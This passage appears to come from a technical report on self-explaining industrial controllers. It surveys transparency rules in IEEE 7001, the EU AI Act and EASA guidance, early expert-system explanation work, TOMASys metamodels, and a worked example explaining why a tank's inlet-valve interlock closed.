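| IEEE 7001-2021 | Information at the lower levels, explanations at the higher ones | Users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers | Voluntary |
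| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information, mostly in instructions | Organisations using high-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Means to understand, override and stop | People assigned to oversee high-risk AI | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explanations of decisions | People affected by the decisions | Applies since August 2026, with critical infrastructure excluded |
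| EASA's AI guidance | Explanations suited to the operation | Pilots and other end users | Not binding |

#### IEEE 7001-2021

IEEE, an engineering body, publishes the standard that comes closest to describing a self-explaining controller. Winfield and colleagues, who helped draft it, explain its structure in *IEEE P7001* (2021). The standard treats transparency as honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the recipient. It has a separate 0-to-5 scale for each group of recipients.

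For users, Level 1 requires only a manual with example situations, and Level 2 requires interactive training material. At Level 3, the user can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done. At Level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation, and at Level 5 it explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs. For accident investigators, the levels concern what the system records. The tank's supervisor would want at least Level 3. A buyer who only asks for a system assessed under IEEE 7001 might get one that comes with only a good manual, so a contract needs to specify both the group and the level.

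Leue and colleagues cite this standard and the EU AI Act as recognising that systems need to be explainable. They also report that Walke and colleagues analysed the Act and found its rules too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

#### The EU AI Act: who and when

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The tank's level loop and interlock are systems of this kind, as was MCAS.

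Suppose instead that the tank belongs to a drinking-water works that installs a pressure monitor based on machine learning. The Act's strictest rules for products and services apply to "high-risk" systems. According to RTR, Austria's communications regulator, these include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system as an example.

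High-risk systems are harder to identify in the control room. The European Commission counts an AI system that detects anomalies in an electricity grid as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. It does not count one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check, because it considers that this only enriches the operator's decision. But that decision may be whether to shut down, so the same system could fit both descriptions. The status of an AI program that only explains the controller is also unclear. The amended Act counts a component as serving a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the preamble to the amendment excludes mere "user assistance". But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a false explanation could persuade the supervisor to force the valve open.

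The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, days before those rules were due to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which Annex I lists. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

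A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, and further units of the same model share the exemption. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Industrial controllers often stay in service for decades, so a private water company could run an AI controller installed in 2027 for a long time without these duties applying to its supplier.

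#### What Articles 13, 14 and 86 ask for

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, in this case the water company. The system must come with instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and logs. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The supplier has to describe this ability only if the system has it, and a thorough manual could meet the requirement.

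According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. All this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Interpretation has to take account of the tools available, but the article does not require a supplier to build a tool that states reasons. For the tank, a pressure display, a clear manual and a stop button that leaves the inlet valve shut might well be enough.

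Article 14 requires that supervisors be able to understand the system as well as intervene, but it lets the supplier decide where that understanding comes from. Of Wiener's questions, it covers what the system is doing and, through knowledge of the system's limits, what it might do next. It covers why the system acts only as far as supervisors need this to interpret the output. Whether these powers would give the supervisor real control of the plant is a separate question.

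Only Article 86 uses the word "explanations" for something a person can claim, and that person is the one affected by a decision, not the supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, anyone whom a decision affects legally or in a similarly significant way can obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused loan would be a typical case. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so a household that lost its water when the valve closed could not use it either. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions defining which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much anyone can claim before then.

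#### Aircraft and machines

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft. The Act leaves certain sectors to bring AI requirements into their own safety law, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail among them. The Omnibus added machinery to this group, so the factory robot that stops when a worker comes too close would come under machinery law if its safety system used AI.

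For machinery, the Commission must adopt requirements that reflect the AI Act's high-risk rules and apply by 2 August 2028. For aviation, rule-makers must only take the high-risk requirements "into account", under a paragraph added to seven articles of the aviation regulation and reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. They could therefore consider Article 14 and still write something quite different.

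The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does most of the writing. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02, uses the term "operational explainability" for what the person using a system in service needs, as distinct from what engineers and investigators need. It calls for understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the system produces its results, at the right level of detail and the right time. Applicants should decide how much explanation the user needs for each output, and let the user ask for more. Of all these texts, this one is closest to what the tank's supervisor would want, and its explanations are meant for the person at the controls.

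EASA published the latest version of its guidance, Proposed Issue 03, for comment in June 2026. This version extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts; and "advanced automation", where the human user may be far away or absent during the operation. If nobody is in the cockpit, explanations would have to go to someone on the ground or to an investigator afterwards. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA stated the general principle that explanations should fit the safety and operational context, and warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

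A concept paper is not binding, but EASA has also proposed formal specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, the agency had not yet responded to them as of September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

A system like MCAS, which follows a fixed rule and does not learn, falls under older law. Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards for large airliners, which has a close European counterpart, requires flight-deck equipment to behave in a way that is predictable and unambiguous to the crew and to let them intervene. The FAA adopted the section in 2013, after Boeing had applied for approval of the MAX. The section does not require the equipment to tell the crew why it acted.

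## What the stored metamodel contains

The metamodel has to cover the system's parts, goals, rules and modes, and the priorities among the rules. It also has to contain the reasons the controller gives, because a program can report only what it can look up or work out. The supplier has to store these reasons in a form that a program can read while the system is running. A plant owner can ask in the contract for a controller that gives reasons, even though no regulation requires it.

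### The plant model, the trace and the code

A program could use the plant model to predict how fast the level will fall while the inlet valve is shut, but that model doesn't describe interlocks. The trace records the pressure and the valve command, but not whether one caused the other.

The program code comes closest to the metamodel, since it contains the rules themselves. A simplified version for the tank is two lines long:

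```
valve = 100 × (2.0 − level) + 50
if pressure > 6.0: valve = 0
```

The controller runs these lines repeatedly. The first calculates the valve opening from the level, and the second replaces the result with zero if the pressure is too high. The interlock has priority only because its line comes last. If a programmer swapped the lines, the level loop would overwrite the interlock's command, and the valve would stay open at 6.3 bar. The code doesn't indicate that the order matters or what would go wrong above 6.0 bar. An engineer could guess both, but a program can explain them to the supervisor only if somebody has written them down.

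### Why replaying the rules was not enough

Builders of medical expert systems ran into this problem in the 1970s. An expert system is a program that gives advice by applying rules that its designers collected from specialists. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University, used several hundred such rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. It worked backwards from a possible infection, looking for rules that could establish whether the patient had it and asking the doctor for the facts those rules required.

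A doctor who did not see why MYCIN had asked a question could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion. HOW listed the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion. These answers were accurate because they came from the same rules that produced the advice. A controller built this way could answer the question about 14:02 well by displaying the interlock's rule and the pressure reading.

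The weakness became clear when William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to calcium in growing teeth and stains them, but MYCIN did not store this fact, so typing WHY could never retrieve it. Students had to learn the rule by rote, and a doctor could not tell from it when to make an exception. A doctor who knows that the danger is stained teeth may well give the drug anyway if the infection is life-threatening and no other drug works.

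Clancey found that even the order of a rule's conditions could depend on knowledge the rule did not state. One rule about meningitis checked that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism. This order kept the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but the rule never stated that children rarely are. The order of the two lines in the tank's code likewise depends on an unstated decision.

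Randall Davis, also at Stanford, had already made some of this hidden knowledge explicit. He wrote metarules, which are rules about which other rules to try first. One was that, for a patient with a pelvic abscess, the program should try the rules about one group of bacteria before those about another. The program could display metarules just as it displayed ordinary rules, because they had the same form.

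Clancey and Reed Letsinger went further in NEOMYCIN (1981), a reworked version of MYCIN, by writing metarules that described a general method of diagnosis without mentioning particular diseases. One step in the method was to look for evidence that separates competing hypotheses, so the program could justify a question by naming the diagnoses it was trying to tell apart. The tank needs only one metarule, that the interlock overrides the level loop.

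William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started with a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program could translate its own code into English but could not justify it. To supply the missing reasons, Swartout had a second program write the adviser in *XPLAIN* (1983). He gave the second program facts about causes and effects in the heart, along with general principles, such as reducing the dose when a patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. The second program turned these into specific steps and recorded how it derived each one.

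If the doctor wanted to know why the adviser asked for the patient's calcium level, XPLAIN could use the record to explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so the adviser reduces the dose when calcium is high.

Swartout's record contains the reason that produced each step, while a comment added to the code later may be a plausible guess by a programmer who never met the designer. But his method requires somebody to formalise the medical principles before the program is written, and he rebuilt only parts of the digitalis adviser this way.

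### The tank's metamodel

Based on these examples, the tank's metamodel should contain the rules, the priority between them and the reason for each. It also needs the parts, so that the controller can name the sensor an answer relies on, and the modes, so that it can state which rule is controlling the valve.

| Kind of entry | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Level sensor; one pressure sensor; inlet valve with a position sensor | The rules need these readings, and the valve's position shows whether a command took effect |
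| Goal 1 | Hold the level at 2.0 m | The rest of the plant needs a steady supply |
| Goal 2 | Keep the pressure below 7.5 bar | The tank's maker rates it for no more than that |
| Rule: level loop | Valve opening = 100 × (2.0 − level) + 50 | Serves goal 1; in trials, a higher gain made the level swing up and down |
| Rule: interlock | Shut the inlet valve when the pressure passes 6.0 bar | Serves goal 2; the pressure can rise by another 1.0 bar while the valve closes |
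| Rule: reset | Release the interlock only when the pressure is below 5.5 bar and the supervisor presses reset | Stops the valve from opening and closing repeatedly, and gives somebody time to find the cause |
| Priority | The interlock overrides the level loop and manual control | A burst tank is much worse than a low one |
| Modes | Automatic: the level loop moves the valve. Manual: the supervisor does. Tripped: the interlock holds it shut | Supervisors need manual control for maintenance and for faults in the level loop |

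Only the right-hand column is missing from the code. If the supervisor wants to raise the limit to 6.5 bar to keep the plant supplied, the rule alone gives no grounds for or against the change. The reason shows that the pressure could then reach 7.5 bar before the valve closed, using up the whole safety margin. It also shows what might justify a higher limit, such as a valve that closes faster.

The table does not include the current mode or the 6.3 bar reading, which belong in the trace. It also leaves out the equations for how the tank fills, which belong in the plant model. The designers used the plant model to work out the 1.0 bar figure, but the metamodel needs only the result.

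### A vocabulary for describing controllers

A hand-made table is enough for one tank. For one program to search the descriptions of many different controllers, those descriptions must use the same kinds of entry with the same meanings.

Software engineers, unfortunately, already call such a shared vocabulary a "metamodel", meaning the language in which people write models. UML, a common notation for software diagrams, has a metamodel that defines what a class or a connection is, and an engineer's diagram is a model written in that language. In this sense the tank's table is only a model, and its metamodel would be the list of the kinds of entry it permits: parts, goals, rules, priorities, modes and reasons.

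TOMASys, the Teleological and Ontological Metamodel for Autonomous Systems, combines the two senses. "Teleological" refers to what the system is for, and "ontological" to what it consists of. Hernández Corbato developed it in his doctoral thesis in Madrid, *Model-based Self-awareness Patterns for Autonomy* (2013), and later continued the work at Delft. TOMASys is a metamodel in the software engineer's sense. Engineers use its vocabulary to describe a particular robot, which stores the description and consults it while working. Hernández Corbato calls this description the run-time model, and it is equivalent to the tank's table.

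These are the main classes in TOMASys, with examples from the tank.

| Class | What it describes | At the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Something the system can do | Regulate the level |
| Function design | One way of doing it | The level loop, with a level sensor and an inlet valve |
| Role | What a part must do in a design | Measure the level |
| Objective | A function the system needs to perform now | Hold the level at 2.0 m |
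| Component | An actual part and its condition | The level sensor, in working order |
| Function grounding | The design and parts now serving an objective | The level loop, running on that sensor and valve |

Engineers define the functions, function designs and roles, which stay the same while the system runs. Objectives, components and function groundings change from moment to moment, so TOMASys stores some information that would go into the trace at the tank. Hernández Corbato restricted TOMASys to the system's structure because dynamics were too difficult to include, so a robot that uses it still needs a separate plant model.

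The metamodel exists so that the system can repair itself. A second controller, the metacontroller, treats the first controller as its plant. It monitors the first controller's parts, compares what they achieve with the system's requirements, and rearranges them when something fails. It must act much more slowly than the first controller, or its interventions could make the system unstable. Hernández Corbato tested the idea on a patrolling robot, which recovered from laser sensor failures by reconfiguring itself.

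Hernandez Corbato, Milosevic and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-control and Self-Awareness for the UX-1 Autonomous Underwater Robot*, applied the TOMASys metamodel to a robot that surveys flooded mines, where no human operator can reach it in real time. They stored both the metamodel and a description of the robot in one ontology, a collection of facts and rules that standard reasoning software can process. One module contains the TOMASys classes, and the other lists the robot's thrusters, controllers and designs as instances of those classes.

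The software uses rules to trace the effects of a fault. If a component fails, the role it filled is no longer filled, so the grounding that depends on that role fails, and so does the objective that the grounding served. The stored designs then provide possible replacements for the failed grounding. For example, a PID motion controller works best but requires propulsion of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another controller is slightly less effective in general but works better when thrust is weak. Hernandez Corbato and colleagues checked this reasoning on invented scenarios that covered four of the robot's eight thrusters.

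The same chain could answer a supervisor's question after the dive. The robot changed its motion controller because a thruster failed and the remaining thrust was too weak for the old controller. But the description was built for choosing configurations, so it doesn't contain every reason an explanation might need. It contains the threshold of 0.7 but not the tests or calculations behind it, much as MYCIN contained the age limit for tetracycline but not the reason for it.

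Other researchers have found gaps in TOMASys that matter for explanation as well as repair. According to *ROSA* (2025), TOMASys does not record how a robot's functions relate to its actions. Without that link, a program could report that the navigation function had failed, but not which part of the mission this prevented. *Can I do it* (2024) argues that TOMASys describes only the inner workings of the system and cannot relate a failure to conditions outside it.

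The second objection applies more to the original version than to its successors. *Runtime Architecture and Task Plan Co-Adaptation for Autonomous Robots with Metaplan* (2023) lists environmental attributes among the elements of TOMASys. In *Plan your Self-Adaptation!*, Rezende Silva, John and colleagues (2026) describe an underwater robot with three search patterns at different altitudes, each requiring a minimum water visibility. From such an entry, a program could explain that the robot went lower because the water had become murky. They also extend the description to cover which functions each action needs, which addresses the complaint in *ROSA*.

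### Whether a good controller must have a model

The underwater robot needs a description of itself because it has to repair itself. Some writers make the stronger claim that any good controller must contain a model. They usually cite a theorem from Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, where "regulator" means controller, but the proof establishes less than the title states.

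They consider a system whose state S varies with fixed probabilities, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. For the tank, S could be the pressure, R the valve command and Z what then happens to the tank. The regulator may choose its actions partly at random, so a set of probabilities p(R | S) describes it completely. It is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy of the outcomes:

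H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

According to the theorem, a mapping h: S → R relates the system's states to the actions of the simplest optimal regulator, so this regulator always responds to the same state with the same action.

The proof is by contradiction. It starts with an optimal regulator that, in some state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. The regulator could instead favour whichever outcome is already more likely overall. This would make their probabilities more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. If A and B were the only outcomes, a shift from 60:40 to 70:30 would lower it from 0.97 to 0.88 bits. But an optimal regulator can't be improved, so all its actions in any one state must lead to the same outcome. Choosing among them at random therefore has no benefit, and removing the randomness leaves one action for each state,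 which is the mapping h.

Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model of the system, but only in a very weak sense of the word. The tank's interlock qualifies because it assigns "shut" to every pressure above 6.0 bar and "leave alone" to every other, though this rule doesn't describe the tank. They also concede that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but describe those as unnecessarily complex. Low entropy doesn't guarantee safety either, since a regulator that burst the tank every time would have a perfectly predictable outcome.

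Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator can observe the system's state perfectly, and that a regulator that only copied this state to its output would count as a model. He then proves a stronger result for regulators that receive information in stages, keep as little of it as possible, and must be ready for many different decisions they cannot foresee. An optimal regulator of this kind has to store the equivalent of a probability estimate of the system's state, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

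The theorem therefore gives some support to storing a plant model, especially with Wentworth's conditions, but none to storing a metamodel, because the regulator is a model of the system it regulates, not of itself. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. Even when a system regulates its own internal state, as an animal regulates its body temperature, these beliefs are about its environment.

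The theorem also applies one level up, where the metacontroller's plant is the controller. But there it implies only that the simplest optimal metacontroller always responds to the same fault with the same repair. A list that pairs faults with repairs would satisfy the theorem without containing any reasons.

Sanz, López and colleagues (2007) argue separately for self-models in *Principles for consciousness in integrated cognitive control*. Feedback corrects an error only after it appears, but a controller that can predict its plant can act earlier. Because the controller also affects what happens next, they argue that it will do better still if it can predict itself and the plant together. They conclude that a single model of the task, the environment and the system itself gives the best performance. Their main motive is robustness, and they want to move responsibility for it from engineers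 and operators to the system.

The tank illustrates their argument. Suppose the level is low and the pressure is 5.9 bar. The plant model predicts that opening the valve to 90 percent will push the pressure past 6.0 bar. Only a controller that also has a description of its own interlock can predict that the valve will then shut and stay shut until somebody presses reset. That controller could choose a smaller opening that delivers more liquid in the end.

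This is an argument from analogy, and not every controller needs a self-model. The level loop works without one. A self-model helps when a controller's choices depend on its own parts and rules, as when the underwater robot selects thrusters. Even then, the controller needs only accurate rules to work well, not the reasons for them. A metacontroller can switch to a different pair of thrusters without any record of why the designers preferred the first pair. The reasons are therefore worth storing only for the people who need them, such as a supervisor considering whether to raise the pressure limit.

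### Sources of the metamodel and their costs

An engineer who knew the tank well could quickly write its table by hand. For a larger system this takes a lot of work, because the author needs to understand how the system behaves in many situations, and someone has to revise the description whenever the software changes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to obtain the description from something that already exists.

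The design work is the obvious source for the metamodel, but Hernández, Bermejo-Alonso and Sanz (2018) observe in *A self-adaptation framework based on functional knowledge for augmented autonomy in robots* that the knowledge linking a robot's design to its mission usually stays in the engineers' minds and is missing from the finished robot. They propose that engineers record the design in a formal notation, which software would then convert into the description the robot uses. Hernández Corbato had argued in his thesis that this can take minimal extra effort with the right tools.

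That estimate assumes the project keeps one complete formal model of the design from the start. If the electrical, mechanical and software engineers each keep their own model, somebody has to write a conversion for each and reconcile the results. An old plant with only paper drawings would have no formal model to convert.

*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) starts from the formal specification that engineers use to verify a system's behaviour. Its example is a controller that takes a self-driving car across a junction. The specification is a timed automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows. Each arrow has a condition for following it and an action to perform, and clocks limit how long the system may stay in a state.

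The method works backwards from each action to the conditions that can lead to it. For example, the car may abort a crossing because its path could collide with another car's, another car has a higher priority, or another car's priority is higher by at least a constant s. Engineers then remove the branches that do not matter for the purpose or the audience, so that a passenger does not get explanations of internal counters. Finally, an expert adds information that the automaton lacks, in this case that a priority higher by at least s means an emergency vehicle, which has the right of way.

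For the tank, the extraction would produce the rule that the valve shuts when the pressure passes 6.0 bar, but not the tank's rating of 7.5 bar or the time the valve takes to close. It automates the part of the metamodel that MYCIN already had, and the expert still has to supply most of the missing reasons. Schwammberger and Klös suggest that formalised requirements or traffic rules might supply some of these reasons automatically.

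The specification must also be complete and correct, since any gap or error in it will pass into the explanations. Many controllers have no such specification, and writing one just to extract an explanation model would take the effort that extraction is meant to save. Schwammberger and Klös describe the process but do not implement it, so the saving in effort is still untested.

A program can also learn a description by observing the system, for example by fitting a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to its logs. This needs little manual modelling and works even when the design documents are lost, but the program can learn only from logged events. If the tank's log has one reading per minute, for example, the highest pressure recorded with the valve open might be 5.7 bar, and the lowest at which the interlock held it shut might be 6.2 bar. Any limit between these values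 would fit the data.

If the pressure never rose high enough to trigger the interlock during the period the log covers, the learned tree will not include the interlock, which is the rule the supervisor is most likely to ask about. Engineers could trigger the missing events on purpose, but deliberately overpressurising a tank is expensive and possibly dangerous. Even then, the tree would lack the reasons for its rules, because a log does not contain them.

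Learning is more useful as a check on a human-written description. If the log shows the valve repeatedly shutting at 5.2 bar in automatic mode while the level is low, contrary to the written rule, either the equipment is faulty or the rule is wrong, and an engineer can find out which.

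## How an answer is computed from the metamodel

The tank's metamodel lists rules and reasons that hold at any time, but a supervisor who asks about 14:02 wants to know about one event. To answer, a program has to combine the metamodel with the trace and pick out the few entries that mattered for that event. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, mostly as sketches or small prototypes.

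### Monitor, analyse, build, explain

*Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) sets out the MAB-EX scheme, which several later designs use. The scheme adapts IBM's loop for autonomic computing so that the last two steps build and deliver an explanation instead of planning and executing a change. MAB-EX can run beside any controller, including an old one that never reconfigures itself.

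The example is a road with roadworks in one lane. Cars from both directions share the other lane. Each approaching car registers with an obstacle controller, which replies "pass" or "stop". One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the opposite side and the road ahead looks empty. The driver cannot yet see that another car is coming through the narrow section, or that an emergency vehicle has registered at the far end.

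In the monitoring step, the program records the car's lane and the controller's reply. A fuller system would also record speeds, the driver's questions and the explanations it has already given.

In the analysis step, the program decides whether anything needs explaining. A question from the driver always does. If there is no question, the program looks for contradictory commands or departures from earlier behaviour, ignoring changes that the user caused. In the narrow-road example, the only trigger is a car in the open lane being refused passage. For the tank, a sensible trigger would be the valve closing while the level is below the setpoint.

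Garlan and Schmerl (2022), in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, treat the decision whether to explain as a trade-off. An explanation may help an operator catch a bad decision, but it can delay the action, and the operator may overrule a good decision. Their method uses probabilities to estimate whether explaining would improve the overall result, and they evaluated it on a realistic industrial control system. The delay matters when the controller waits for the operator's approval. The tank's interlock doesn't wait, so explaining its action takes only the supervisor's attention.

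In the building step, the program uses an explanation model, which links events to the system's reactions and so serves as the metamodel. This produces an internal list of reasons. In the last step, the program turns the list into words or pictures that suit the recipient. The stopped driver reads that other cars are coming through and that a priority vehicle has registered.

If the explanation model does not cover a behaviour, the program cannot explain it. Blumreiter and colleagues therefore add a learning component that updates the model, perhaps by asking an expert, so that the program can explain the behaviour if it happens again.

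### A tree of causes or a set of scenarios

Blumreiter and colleagues consider building the explanation the hardest step, and they compare two ways of doing it. One is a hand-drawn tree whose root is the observed event, "vehicle stops", and whose branches are the possible reasons. Each node has a condition on the system's variables and a sentence in plain language. The program follows the branches whose conditions hold and collects their sentences, which become more detailed further down.

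Such a tree requires little or no change to the controller, because the program only reads variables. Researchers have already used trees of this kind to answer questions from operators of underwater vehicles. Michael, Schwammberger and Wortmann (2024), in *Explaining Cyber-Physical System Behavior with Digital Twins*, propose deriving the trees from several design models and merging the branches that match. Their method needs models that change in discrete steps, so it could handle the tank's interlock but not the continuous formula of the level loop.

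A condition can hold without being the cause, so a tree that checked only the pressure could give the interlock as the reason a valve didn't move when the valve was actually jammed. The tree also covers only the causes its author foresaw.

The alternative is a set of executable scenarios, short programs that specify what must, may or must not happen. One scenario grants entry to any car that registers. Another forbids entry while a car is coming through from the other side, and a third forbids it while a priority vehicle is on the list. Each scenario has a comment giving its reason. The scenarios run alongside the system, and when the controller refuses entry, the program collects the comments from the scenarios that required the refusal.

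The program can also use scenarios to answer follow-up questions. If the driver asks why a priority vehicle is on the list, the program searches the earlier states for the event that put it there. It finds that an emergency vehicle registered, which triggered a scenario that adds such vehicles to the list. The tree cannot do this because it checks conditions on particular states and cannot describe a sequence of them.

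Blumreiter and colleagues suggested that the scenarios could themselves be the controller's code. This would remove the risk that the description and the controller differ, but a plant owner with an existing controller would have to replace it. They sketched both methods but tested neither on drivers, and they left open how to explain why something did not happen.

### Links, local explainers and histories

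Under MAB-EX the program looks for causes after something triggers an explanation. Drechsler and colleagues propose recording the causes as events occur. A software layer observes the system through a simplified model that replaces exact signals with descriptions, such as a motor that "turns forward with high speed". The layer links each event to the earlier events that triggered it and to the part of the specification that required it. At the tank, the chain would run from the pressure passing 6.0 bar to the interlock tripping, then to the command of zero and the closed valve. To answer a question, the program follows the links backwards.

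Memory limits the length of these chains. Drechsler and colleagues would cut off the oldest links but keep the state in which the remaining chain starts. A week later the program might still have a record that the interlock had tripped but no record of why. They also want designers to check automatically, before the system goes into service, that every observable action has an explanation attached, which would reveal some gaps.

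A large plant has many controllers, often from different suppliers, and there may be no single program that has information about all of them. Most explanation methods assume that one agent makes all the decisions, as Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*. In *A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes*, Houze, Diaconescu and colleagues (2022) instead give each device its own explanatory component, which translates the device's readings into shared terms such as "cold". A central program called Spotlight coordinates the components and assembles the full answer.

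If the bedroom is cold, for example, the thermometer's component could report the low temperature, the heater's component that the heater is off, and the window's component that an open window switched the heater off. Spotlight needs no information about heaters or windows, so a new device can be added while the system is running. The researchers tried this on a scale model of a house with real sensors. *SmartEx* (2024), which describes a rival smart-home system, notes that the design handles only simple rule-based systems.

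A goal model links a system's goals to the possible ways of achieving them, so the system's behaviour can be traced to the requirement it serves. Kristopher Welsh, Nelly Bencomo and others added claims, which are the assumptions behind a choice. *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability* (Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system monitors these claims and uses their current state to explain why it has adapted.

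The tank's limit of 6.0 bar assumes that the pressure rises by no more than 1.0 bar while the valve closes. If the valve wears and the rise reaches 1.6 bar, the pressure would exceed the tank's rating of 7.5 bar. A controller that can adjust its own limit might lower it to 5.7 bar and give the slow valve as the reason. This would explain a change in the rules, but the supervisor at 14:02 is asking about an event that the rules produced.

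Parra-Ullauri and colleagues store the system's whole history in a graph database. At each time step, the database records the goals, the observations, the decision and the estimates behind it, and users can query any moment while the system runs. Their test system copies data between servers and chooses between a network layout that saves energy and one that is more reliable. Because it plans ahead, it sometimes accepts a short-term loss that looks like a mistake.

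One query, meant to reassure a worried user, finds past decisions after which an unmet goal first slipped further and then improved. It found 29 in a run of 2,000 steps. In one of them, the estimated probability that the reliability goal was met fell from 0.852 to 0.841 and then rose to 0.935. However, the query returns only the cases that recovered, so it doesn't show how often a similar decision turned out badly, which a user would also need to know to judge whether to intervene.

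### The tank's answer

The tank is simple enough to work through completely. Suppose the trace has one row every ten seconds:

| Time | Level | Pressure | Mode | Valve command | Valve position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:40 | 1.62 m | 5.6 bar | Automatic | 88% | 88% |
| 14:01:50 | 1.61 m | 5.9 bar | Automatic | 89% | 89% |
| 14:02:00 | 1.60 m | 6.3 bar | Tripped | 0% | 89% |
| 14:02:10 | 1.59 m | 6.5 bar | Tripped | 0% | 0% |

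When the supervisor asks why the valve closed, the program goes through these steps:

1. It finds the event in the trace. The position dropped to zero by 14:02:10, after the command dropped to zero at 14:02:00. The valve therefore obeyed a command. If the command had stayed at 89 percent, the program would report a valve fault and stop there.
2. It looks in the metamodel for everything that can command the valve, and finds the level loop, the interlock and the supervisor in manual mode.
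3. It checks each of these against the row for 14:02:00. The tank was not in manual mode. The level loop's formula gives 90 percent. The interlock's condition holds, because 6.3 is more than 6.0, and its command is zero.
4. It applies the priority entry, under which the interlock overrides the level loop. The predicted command is zero, which matches the trace.
5. It looks up the reason for the interlock and the rule for releasing it.

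The program can then reply: "The inlet valve closed at 14:02 because the pressure reached 6.3 bar and the interlock shuts the valve above 6.0. The interlock overrides the level loop, which would have opened the valve to 90 percent. The limit protects the tank, which is rated for 7.5 bar. The valve will stay shut until the pressure is below 5.5 bar and you press reset."

If the predicted command in step 4 does not match the trace, the program should withhold this answer, because something outside the metamodel moved the valve.

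### Why closed rather than open?

The supervisor expected the valve to open, so the question means "Why did it close rather than open?" The answer to this contrastive question should give whatever made the difference between the two outcomes. The valve needed power to close, but it would also have needed power to open, so power is not the difference.

To test whether the pressure caused the valve to close, the program changes the pressure and recalculates. With 5.9 bar in the row for 14:02:00 and everything else the same, the interlock does not trip, the level loop stays in control and the command is 90 percent. The pressure therefore explains why the valve closed rather than opened.

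The program must change the right reading. Suppose the pressure has fallen back to 5.9 bar by 14:05 and the supervisor asks why the valve is still closed. A program that only compares the current pressure with 6.0 bar will find no reason. The interlock has stayed tripped since 14:02, so the program must go back to the moment of the trip or look at the reset rule. The useful answer is that nobody can reset the interlock until the pressure drops below 5.5 bar.

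Other contrasts lead to other answers. The valve closed at 14:02 rather than 14:01 because the pressure had not yet reached the limit at 14:01. It closed fully rather than halfway because the interlock's rule has only one command, and that answer comes from the metamodel without the trace.

Supervisors often do not say what behavior they expected instead. In *Automated Self-Explanation of Expected versus Perceived Behavior for Interacting Digital Systems*, Alkhiyami, Martino and Fey (2026) compute the explanation from a model of what the recipient expects. In one of their cases, a traffic controller orders self-driving cars to proceed, but one brakes because it has detected a pedestrian. The traffic controller's model of a car has three states (stop, slow and proceed), while the car's own model has nine.

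The algorithm writes both models as logical formulas covering a fixed number of steps, adds the assumptions on each side, and requires the two models to agree. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, finds no solution and returns a group of statements that cannot all be true. The algorithm then removes the car's assumptions one at a time, in order of weights that the designers can set, until the contradiction disappears, and gives the removed assumptions as the explanation.

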